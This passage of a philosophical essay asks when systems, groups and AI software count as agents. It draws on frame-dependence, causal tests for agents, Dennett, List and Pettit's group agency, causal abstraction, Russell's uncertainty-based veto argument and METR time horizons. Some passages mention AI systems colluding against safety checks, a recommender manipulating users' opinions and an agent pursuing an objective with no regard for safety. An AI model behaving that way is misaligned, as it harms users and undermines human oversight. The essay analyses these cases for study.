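In these examples the existence of an agent was taken for granted, and only its boundary was in doubt. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether there is an agent at all also depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. The paper defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and adapts four conditions from earlier work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its actions to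 pursue that goal. Each condition requires the observer to make a choice, and together these choices make up a *frame*.

For the boundary, Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of the person's means of acting and observing. Someone who feels their way across a dark room with it is using it much like a longer arm, while someone who turns it over to look at the bark is examining an object. (For the claim that important quantities move with the boundary, the paper cites a proposition of Jiang's that is really about whether data can confirm certain assumptions. Jiang's list of boundary-dependent quantities does support the claim.)

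The second condition separates a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, because the wall's movement comes from the ball and its operator. To apply this distinction generally, an observer must choose which causes to include in the description. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, treated the distinction as a matter of degree. They evolved small simulated creatures that moved sideways to catch or avoid falling blocks, and measured how much of each movement was caused by internal components and how much by sensors. Internal components made up a larger share of the immediate causes in creatures with one sensor than in those with two. The researchers also traced the causes of those causes up to 15 steps back, so an observer must also choose how far back to go.

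Goals are harder still, because any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be said to have that goal. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, or of making people believe it is a rock. Mathematically, if every outcome has a reward of zero, every action is optimal. An observer therefore can't identify a system's goal from its behavior alone, and needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule out goals like the rock's.

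Whether a system *adapts* depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so its output adapts to the temperature. But its rule never changes, so someone who expects an adaptive system to revise its rule will say the thermostat doesn't adapt.

The argument is stronger for some of these conditions than for others. Choosing a boundary may only mean saying which thing one is talking about. A suitcase weighs more with the clothes in it, but nobody concludes that weight depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues recognize that this condition may look different from the rest, and they don't rest their case on it. The goal condition supports their argument more strongly, because an observer who has already picked out the thermostat still needs a principle for deciding whether it has a goal.

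They also call the choices "arbitrary", which can mean that the data don't dictate them or that there is no reason to prefer one to another. Their examples support only the first meaning, and the paper leaves open how to choose a frame well. The examples also don't show that the answer changes with the frame for every system. A thermostat might be an agent in some sensible frames but not others, while a person might be an agent in every useful frame. The paper offers a philosophical argument without formally defining a frame, so nobody can yet check this across all frames.

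### Markov blankets

It might be possible to find the boundary statistically, without help from an observer. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside doesn't help you predict the inside, and vice versa. An animal's blanket might consist of its senses and muscles, since the world affects its inner workings only through the senses and the animal affects the world only through the muscles. Abel and colleagues mention Markov blankets as one way to make the boundary exact.

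But blankets are too common to single out one boundary. A cell has a blanket, and so do the organ it belongs to, the animal and arguably the herd. In the warehouse case, the task description and the uploaded pictures form a blanket around the photographer, if nothing else connects the photographer to the software. The messages between copies form a blanket around each copy, and the company's dealings with the outside world form one around the company. A blanket also screens the animal and the world from each other in the same way, so we can't tell from the statistics which side is the agent.

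Some researchers add that an agent must actively maintain its boundary against disturbance. This requirement may exclude a rock, but it doesn't help us choose between a cell and the animal it belongs to, since both maintain themselves. It might also exclude an AI agent that plans well but relies on people to keep its servers running.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing whether a system is an agent by changing what its actions do. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does count, since it would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more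 sensitive to cost.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle one of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but there is ice, and 25% of the time it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter then makes the ice worse, raising the chance of slipping to 75%, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese will start heading left. This change of policy identifies the choice of direction as a decision.

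The experimenter can also find out which goal the decision serves. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to getting the cheese. Repeating such experiments for every variable produces a diagram that shows the decisions, the goals, and which of them belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

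A thermostat fails this test on its own. If its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most software trained by reinforcement learning, whose policy is frozen after training. The warehouse agent probably passes on its own, because if it received a message that the website had stopped delivering pictures, it could look for another way to inspect the roof without retraining. The photographer works for that agent but still counts as an agent under the test, since they would, for instance, stay at home if they learned that the fee would never arrive.

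The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. A model of a thermometer's design could include the blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. The test identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal when all three are included. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the readings are left out instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the goal. Kenton and colleagues find each answer reasonable because people talk about designing an instrument in all three ways. They also warn that a coarser or finer choice of variables may affect whether the test finds an agent at all.

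The procedure has another limit. When a person and a robot pursue exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and say it arises because an assumption doesn't hold. The procedure would also merge the manager and the warehouse agent if both aimed only to keep the stock dry, but that wouldn't be evidence that they had become a single agent.

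### Does anything go?

Even if agency depends on a frame and the observer picks the frame, the observer can still be wrong about what counts as an agent within it. The speed of a passenger on a train is 0 relative to the seat and perhaps 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but somebody who gives it as 40 relative to the track is wrong. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which offers a mathematical definition of an agent, makes a similar point. The definition depends on choices such as what counts as outside and over what period one looks, but the paper denies that this is an arbitrary observer effect, because it compares claims only when those choices match. The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another and nobody has yet produced such rules for agency in general.

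A frame can also be mistaken. Some reinforcement-learning programs have two components, a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* that follows the critic's advice. The causal test finds two agents when all the variables are included, because the actor aims to follow the advice and the critic aims to predict accurately. With fewer variables, it finds one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. But they reject a third, which treats the critic as an agent and the actor as ordinary machinery, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward.

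They found a similar problem in a proposal for recommending content online. The software would be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. A diagram seemed to confirm this. But if engineers build the model from the clicks of past users, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, which in turn change what the software recommends. The software is then influencing people in a goal-directed way that the diagram did not show.

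The main reply to "anything goes", from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that some frames predict better than others. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. Taking the *physical stance* means applying the laws of physics to what it is made of. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really does have beliefs. On his view, whether something has beliefs is therefore an objective matter, though an observer can detect them only by taking that stance.

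In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains how a pattern can be objective even though noticing it depends on a point of view. Imagine an image of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with a few dots out of place. Transmitting the image dot by dot takes 900 bits, while describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. A pattern is real if such a shorter description exists, even if no one ever thinks of it. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice different patterns in the same dots. Similarly, according to the essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, there is an objective fact about how well a given observer can model a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

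This makes the rock an easy case, because saying that it wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. The thermostat is less clear, because Dennett is willing to say that it turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter standard in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different signals, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases. They have the goal in common, so mentioning it explains something that a chemical description would leave out. A single mechanism covers everything a simple thermostat does, so by this standard its goal is only a manner of speaking.

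The warehouse agent is more like the animal. If the photographer cancels, it can advertise again, raise the fee or search for recent pictures, and its goal of completing the inspection predicts all of these better than any one mechanism does. Treating the photographer as the only agent and the software as a notice board would predict the refusal to climb the ladder, but not what happens next. Treating the company as the agent would better predict whether there will be any inspections next year, since the company can replace the software.

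So different frames can be best for different predictions, and the observer still has to decide what to predict and how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Dennett notes that for some purposes it is enough to transmit "bars, with 25% noise" and ignore which dots are wrong. These choices affect which frame is worth using, but not whether a frame's predictions are correct.

### When two frames predict equally well

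Two descriptions of who is acting can both fit everything observed so far but differ on what would happen if the facts changed, so an experiment can sometimes decide between them. Suppose the manager has approved every inspection report for a year. Both "the company inspects its warehouses with the help of software" and "the software inspects the warehouses and a manager signs" fit that record. Now suppose the company sells the stock and no longer cares whether the roof leaks. The manager will cancel the inspections if the first description is right, but the inspections will continue if the second is.

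Other ties would remain after any experiment. We can describe the actor and critic as two agents or one, and Otto as a man who consults a notebook or a system that includes one. As Rupert's position showed, both descriptions of Otto fit everything he does. Predictive success gives no reason to choose in these cases. Dennett held that there would then be no deeper fact to discover, though he thought such ties between rival interpretations very unlikely. Someone who believes that agents have real boundaries can reply that equally good predictions only show the limits of our evidence, and no observation could settle that disagreement either.

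In practice, people can choose the description that suits their purpose. An engineer who has to repair the program will prefer the one with two agents, because the fault may be in the critic alone. This is a good reason to use that description, but not to think it is the only true one. Knowing which description better forecasts the next inspection doesn't settle disputes that aren't about prediction, such as who should pay for the ruined stock.

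## When people and machines together form one agent

Some predictions about the warehouse, such as whether there will be inspections next year, are most accurate when we treat the whole company as the agent. But a company is made up of people, and increasingly software, each with its own aims or instructions. A *group agent* is a collection of members that we can treat as one agent with aims that belong to the group. Philosophers developed the idea for groups of people, but little of it depends on the members being human.

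### What makes a group an agent

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent, building on *Group Agency*, List's 2011 book with the philosopher Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three. A company can meet them too, because its accounts record how the business is doing, its plans set targets, and its staff carry out the plans.

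The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't form a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. List says that workers on strike don't form one either. They coordinate and may share an intention, but each worker still decides and acts individually. A trade union with an executive, a strike fund and a policy would be a better candidate. The users of a popular chatbot clearly don't form a group agent, because they share equipment but no aim, like the subscribers to a telephone network. One translates a letter while another plans a holiday.

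A market is harder to classify. Buyers want low prices, sellers want high ones, and nobody sets a target for the market as a whole. Yet under textbook conditions, a competitive market settles where the total gains from trade are greatest, as if somebody had aimed for that. By List's conditions, this makes the market an agent only if something in it represents that aim.

Members of a group agent don't have to agree. A company's directors can quarrel for years about what it should do, and List still counts the company as an agent if we can't explain its behavior without treating it as one. Economists explain firms as pursuing profit, and students of the Cold War model the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List takes this kind of explanation as evidence that group agents are real. If a good theory requires a property, we have a provisional reason to think that property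 exists. People believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason.

The argument depends on the strong claim that we can't do without group agents. An opponent will say that "the company wants" is shorthand for what its managers and shareholders want. List and Pettit's best reason for doubting this comes from the arithmetic of voting.

### A panel that contradicts itself

Suppose the company appoints a panel of the manager, a surveyor and an AI agent to decide whether the stock can stay in the warehouse over the winter. They agree that it can stay if and only if the roof is sound (P) and the drains are clear (Q).

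| | P: the roof is sound | Q: the drains are clear | P and Q: the stock can stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surveyor | Yes | No | No |
| AI agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses their example of a defendant who is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If three judges divide as the panel does, they find the defendant not liable when they vote on liability, but liable when they vote on the two issues separately.

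A group can even reach a decision that none of its members supports. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has the support of the other two employees, so if the company reasons from the claims, it will give up the pay rise and buy the device.

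A different way of counting votes won't solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions: it works for any combination of rational views, gives every member equal weight, treats every statement alike, and always produces judgments that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them. The winter panel shows this for three members. Two accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are *not* both true. A rule that gives members equal weight and treats statements alike can depend only on the number of votes, so it must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three means rejecting P while accepting "P and Q", which is also a contradiction. This holds whether the rule requires a majority, unanimity or any other number of votes.

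A group therefore has to give something up. The panel could vote only on the roof and the drains and accept what follows, in which case the stock stays. It could vote on the stock and then drop its view about the roof or the drains. It could also give the manager the last word. A group can avoid this choice if its members' votes happen to fit a certain pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that if the members can stand in a line so that, on every statement, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, and so is consistent because that person is. The panel can't line up this way, because the votes on P and on Q put the manager between the other two, but only the manager votes yes on "P and Q".

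Groups that vote on connected questions at different times run into the same difficulty. List and Pettit describe a political party that decides by majority vote in January to promise lower taxes, and in June to promise more defense spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently say.

A group agent thus needs a procedure that can depart from its members' views on a particular issue. The group's view depends on both its members' views and the procedure, so its view on the roof can differ from that of most members. Two groups whose members hold identical views can reach opposite decisions because their procedures differ.

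The procedure may also be software. On the winter panel, the AI agent has one vote in three. But if another AI agent writes up the panel's decision and has to make it coherent, that agent decides the outcome whenever the votes conflict. In the warehouse inspection, one run of the agent already does something similar when it merges the notes of the others.

Some philosophers reply that the procedure doesn't make the individuals irrelevant, because they can vote strategically. Suppose the surveyor wants the stock moved and knows that the panel will reason from its votes on the roof and the drains. An honest vote would keep the stock where it is, so the surveyor votes that the roof is unsound, despite believing it is sound, and the stock is moved. Only someone who knows what the surveyor was doing can then make sense of the panel's official view that the roof is unsound. This is a good reason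 to keep looking at individuals, though it doesn't show that we can always do without the group. We sometimes need facts about a part of the brain to explain what a person does, and we still treat the person as an agent.

### Companies as artificial agents

List goes further and suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence whose "hardware" is social rather than electronic. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems, institutions and other procedures that people carry out much as a computer carries out a program. If agency can run on different kinds of hardware, companies and states are artificial agents that long predate computers. A company that replaces clerks with AI agents would then be changing some of its hardware and could remain the same agent.

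List also notes that people *constitute* a group agent, so a company can't act unless some of its members do. People usually only *cause* an AI system to exist and run, and it may then work with little or no human input. The manager helps constitute the company, while the engineers who trained the model only helped cause the warehouse agent to exist and run.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) object to drawing conclusions about the responsibility of AI agents from that of corporations, partly because a corporation's constituents are human agents. Other critics compare the abilities of corporations and superintelligences. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says a company's intelligence consists almost entirely of people, so it can't improve most of the basic algorithms it runs on. It also has no basic speed advantage over its staff, since a hundred people working side by side don't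 each think faster. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, a term he reserves for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any current human group.

None of this refutes List's claim, because an agent can be slow and unable to redesign itself. Arbital's reasons hold only while the staff are people, because a company that gives most of its roles to AI agents can replace the underlying model and speed up much of its work.

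Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, thinks we often can't treat the people in such a company as the group agent and the software as their equipment. The left-handed employees of a company probably don't form a group agent, because they coordinate only as part of the larger workforce and have no goals as left-handers. Replacing every right-handed employee with an AI agent wouldn't make them one. The only group agent present might be the mixed group of people and AI agents.

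The argument is convincing for the warehouse inspection, where the manager and the photographer communicate only through the AI agent. It is less convincing for a company whose directors are all human and meet every month, since that board could be a group agent with AI staff. To tell these cases apart, we need a test of how the members respond to each other.

### When one description faithfully summarises another

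Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose such a test. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what the group does. This is close to Dennett's criterion for a single system, but they express it mathematically, as a comparison between two descriptions of the same group.

Both descriptions are *causal models*, here meaning sets of variables with rules for how some depend on others, not trained networks. Some variables are events, such as an action or a reward, and others are the *mechanisms* behind them, such as a player's rule for choosing or the chance that an action leads to a certain result. A mechanism is an agent if it always responds to changes in the other mechanisms in the way that maximizes the expected value of some quantity, called its *utility*.

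Every behavior fits some utility function, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if the way it chooses changes in response to at least some change elsewhere.

The *low-level* causal model includes each member of the group. The *high-level* one has fewer variables and may have a single agent where the other has several. The comparison works like this:

1. Say which low-level variables each high-level variable stands for, without using any of them twice.
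2. Say how to translate the low-level values into high-level ones. For example, a thousand individual votes might become one national decision.
3. Say how to translate interventions, which are deliberate changes to the mechanisms. A tax on each citizen might become a change in what the country wants.
4. Make a change at the low level, let everyone respond, and translate the result. Then translate the change itself, make it at the high level, and let the high-level agents respond.

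The high-level model is a faithful summary, or *abstraction*, if both routes give the same probabilities for every change that the translation covers, including no change. It is a *strong* abstraction if, in addition, every change we can describe at the high level corresponds to a change someone could make at the low level.

### The actor and the critic again

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that one can describe an actor and its critic as a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues had accepted this description without arguing for it.

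The simplest version has two actions and two possible states. Suppose action A leads to the good state 80% of the time and action B leads to it 30% of the time. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2. The critic's only objective is to predict the reward accurately, so it predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for A and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for B. The actor's only objective is a high prediction, so it picks A. If an experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.34 and 0.69, and the actor switches to B.

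A single agent that wanted the reward itself would make the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, which makes the single-agent description a strong abstraction. This description also explains why the whole program has an incentive to influence the state, even though a standard analysis of the two components finds no such incentive in either.

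But their translation covers changes to the action, the state and the reward, and the critic doesn't appear in the high-level description. If somebody damages the critic so that it always prefers B, the single-agent description can't represent the damage.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

An example in Jørgensen and colleagues' appendix shows why a common goal doesn't by itself make two agents one, though it is enough for Kenton and colleagues' procedure to merge them. In warehouse terms, suppose the manager and the AI agent can each use an old reporting format or a new one. Each scores 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if their formats don't match.

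If both are using the old format, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may keep using it indefinitely. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick the new format. The single-agent description is therefore not a faithful summary of the pair, because it predicts only one of their two stable outcomes.

If each instead assumes that the other will adapt, both go straight to the new format, and the pair counts as one agent. So whether people and machines form a group agent can depend on how they reason about each other, even when their goals are identical.

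### When a group agent cannot appear

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under a strong abstraction, a group is not a non-trivial agent at the higher level if two conditions hold. First, the members' mechanisms are fixed, so that none of them changes when a mechanism elsewhere changes. Second, the high-level description distinguishes between all the different inputs that the members could receive.

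The condition about inputs is necessary because a vague description of the inputs can make a fixed rule look flexible. A guard who admits anyone with a badge will admit a larger share of visitors if more of them start to carry badges. Somebody who records each input only as "a visitor arrived" might think the guard had become more lenient. Recording the badges too would show that the rule never changed.

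The result implies that we can't create a goal-directed agent just by describing several inflexible parts as one thing. It could reassure somebody who runs a set of fixed scripts. It is less useful for people or capable AI agents, because they adapt when circumstances change. Even if they fail to meet one of the result's conditions, that wouldn't prove that they form a group agent. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results of this kind could help show that AI systems meant to argue against each other, as in some proposed safety checks, are not secretly working together.

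### Five countries and three voting rules

Faithfulness can also be a matter of degree, and Jørgensen and colleagues measured it in a simulation. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each, vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world total. Citizens gain from their country's pollution up to a point and suffer from everybody's. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The experimenters then lowered *a* by various amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

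At the low level, the outcome is a *Nash equilibrium* among all the citizens, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. At the high level, the only agents are the five countries, each with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a small neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes to the citizens alter their countries' utilities. They tested its predictions on 500 other examples and compared them with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the change.

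| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the *VCG* rule, citizens report their utilities, and payments give them an incentive to report truthfully. The country chooses the level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. A sum of these utilities has the same form as a single one, so each country is exactly the kind of agent the high-level model assumes. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. Jørgensen and colleagues call the VCG rule unrealistic and include it as a simple reference case.

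*Median voting* picks the middle of the levels that citizens prefer. A country that uses it isn't guaranteed to behave like an agent with a utility function of the assumed form, but the error is still small.

Under the *random dictator* rule, a lottery in each country selects one citizen, whose preferences decide everything. The network's inputs include the tax's effect on each citizen but not the lottery's winner, and who wins affects the outcome more than the tax does. In the simulation, one citizen's preferred level can be more than three times another's in the same country, leaving aside the harm from world pollution, while the tax lowers *a* by at most 0.1, about a fifth of *a*'s average value. Predictions made without the lottery result therefore have large errors. The network did even worse than the baseline, presumably because it learned accidental patterns from the training lotteries.

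Somebody who knew the winners could still treat each country as an agent for the length of one vote, with the goals of whoever was in charge, but the country had no goal that lasted from one vote to the next. The citizens were the same under all three rules, so the difference in agency came from how the countries combined their views. The discursive dilemma also suggests that whether a group is an agent depends in large part on how it combines its members' views.

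Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept. Its citizens are perfectly rational and have simple utility functions, and it includes no AI agents.

### Running the test on the warehouse

To apply the test to the warehouse, a researcher would first list the participants and what each can do, including the photographer's choice of what to photograph. The researcher would then propose a high-level agent, "the inspection", with a definite goal, such as an accurate report at the lowest cost. The researcher must choose this goal before seeing any results.

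The researcher next needs a set of changes to make, such as doubling the photographer's fee, paying by the picture instead of by the hour, closing the hiring website for a day, replacing the model, or telling the manager that reports are now twice as valuable. If the inspection behaves like one agent, the researcher should be able to predict its response from its goal. For instance, if paying by the picture produces forty photographs of the same door, some part of the arrangement should notice and ask for pictures of the roof.

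The test would need many inspections, since even the pollution study used 1,500 examples. Repeating an inspection is harder with people than with software, because a researcher can restart software but can't make a manager forget last week's report. Researchers would also need to compare several high-level descriptions with each other as well as with a baseline. If "the AI agent inspects the warehouse and uses a photographer" predicts new cases as well as "the inspection is one agent with a photographer in it", the test gives no reason to prefer the larger agent.

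The inspection can have a stable goal even though a different photographer will probably turn up each time, as long as a clear task description and a check of the pictures lead to much the same report whoever takes the job. If the report depends mostly on who happened to be free that afternoon, the inspection is like a country with a random dictator and has no stable goal.

Jørgensen and colleagues outline how their framework might apply to groups of AI agents built on language models, but they haven't yet tested it on such groups. Their mathematics also describes behavior after it has settled into a stable pattern, so it would fit a routine inspection better than the first few attempts, when the manager and the software are still adjusting to each other.

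### Is prediction enough?

One objection is that this test counts too many things as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues mention schools of fish and markets among the groups that people might intuitively regard as collective agents. A market that behaves as if it wanted to maximize the gains from trade could pass the test even though nothing in it has that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they don't claim that rational, goal-driven behavior is all there is to agency.

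List would treat a good result, which shows that something can be interpreted as an agent, only as evidence that it is one. He thinks something is an agent because it has states that represent the world and the goal. A company meets this standard better than a market does, because its budget and minutes record its aims. A country under the VCG rule is a less clear case. No citizen needs to know or care about the total utility, but one could say that the formula for choosing the pollution level records the country's goal.

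Other philosophers require more, for example that members intend to act together and keep track of each other's intentions. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs meet this requirement, but most employees of a large company do not, and neither does the photographer, who may not know that the manager exists. The requirement describes close teamwork well, but it would exclude many of the organizations that List's account is meant to cover.

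The thin notion is enough for Jørgensen and colleagues' purpose of finding out whether several simple AI systems have inadvertently formed a "super-agent" with goals and abilities that none of them has alone. Any harm from such a group would come from its behavior, whether or not it had what List would call beliefs. The thin notion helps much less in deciding whether to blame a group, since we can also predict a dog's behavior from its goals, and we don't hold dogs morally responsible.

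Its more practical weakness is that a prediction supports a claim of agency only for the kinds of change someone has tried. For example, the manager, the AI agent and the photographer may work as one while the roof is sound and the fee is paid, but stop doing so once a bad report would cost one of them money.

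## The case that AI systems are separate agents

The software in the warehouse inspection could be an agent by itself, whether or not the inspection as a whole is one, just as a firm and its accountant can both be agents. Supporters of the *separate-agent view* think the software is an agent, and that keeping advanced AI systems safe means treating them as agents too.

### The argument

Different writers supply different pieces of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

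1. Something is an agent if we can explain and predict its conduct well by saying that it pursues goals. This turns Dennett's intentional stance into a definition.
2. AI agents meet this condition while no person is choosing their steps. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless taxi, whose passenger names a destination and leaves the rest to the car.
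3. The goals that best predict what an AI agent does can differ from the goals of the people who built it, run it or work beside it. Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both argued for this.
4. So people should test and restrain AI systems as distinct agents, as well as supervising the companies and users behind them.

Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities that a system can have more or less of: representing its surroundings, having goals, estimating what each available action is worth, choosing, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty has several of these to a small degree. Nobody proposes to restrain it as an agent, so the conclusion must depend on AI systems having a good deal of planning and independence,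 not just passing a minimal test.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, making a system more intelligent doesn't by itself give it its makers' goals. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) raises a similar worry about the usual way to build AI, which is to give a machine an objective and let it find the best means. People tend to leave things out when they write down objectives. An agent whose only objective is a complete set of pictures at the lowest cost has no reason to avoid the unsafe ladder, even though neither the manager nor the photographer wants anyone on it.

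The argument depends only on Russell's claim about what tends to go wrong, not on Bostrom's claim about what is possible. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people set most of the goals of AI agents, which choose only sub-goals and plans. An agent with that much freedom can still do something that nobody around it wanted.

Russell's remedy would restrain a system *as an agent* by making it uncertain about what people want. Suppose the warehouse agent considers having a locked storeroom opened for the pictures. It estimates a 60% chance that this would be worth 10 to the manager and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20.

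- If the agent goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it drops the plan, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the plan and the manager can veto it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

An agent that is unsure whether its plan is good does best by leaving its manager able to stop it, assuming the manager knows what he wants. If the agent were certain that the plan was good, a veto would add nothing, and a manager who sometimes vetoed good plans by mistake would be an obstacle. Restraining a system through uncertainty works by changing what it has reason to do, so it would be pointless for something that wasn't an agent.

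### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Many people who hold this view think of intelligence as Legg and Hutter do, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for each μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
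- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed computer.
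- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the terms, and Υ is the resulting score.

For example, if there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simpler one and 1.0 in the other scores 0.05 + 0.03125, or about 0.081. The second agent scores lower despite its perfect result in the more complex environment, because simpler environments have more weight. No program can compute the complexity K of every environment, so the formula is an ideal that can't be used as a practical test.

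The formula also doesn't determine where an agent ends, because we have to separate π from μ before we can write it down. If π is the model alone, the harness and the hiring website belong to the environment, but if π includes the photographer, climbing a ladder is one of the agent's own actions. Like the best achievable result in Jiang's examples, the score depends on where we draw the line, so it would be circular to cite the formula as evidence that the AI is separate. The rewards also come from the environment, so a high score reflects success at goals set from outside and doesn't show whether the system has different goals of its own.

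The formula does suggest one practical reason to draw the line near the model. Adding up results across environments only makes sense if we can move the same agent from one environment to another. Engineers can easily do this with a model by running the same weights in many settings, but nobody can do it with a manager, a photographer and whatever understanding they have developed together. Testers rely on a model's portability when they run it through a set of scenarios.

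### How long AI agents work unaided

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how much AI agents can do without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise doing the tasks. If a model succeeds at half the jobs that take a person two hours, its horizon is two hours, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

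*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would mean about a tenfold increase in a year. In the narrower field of cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute also found a doubling every few months, and the pace has picked up.

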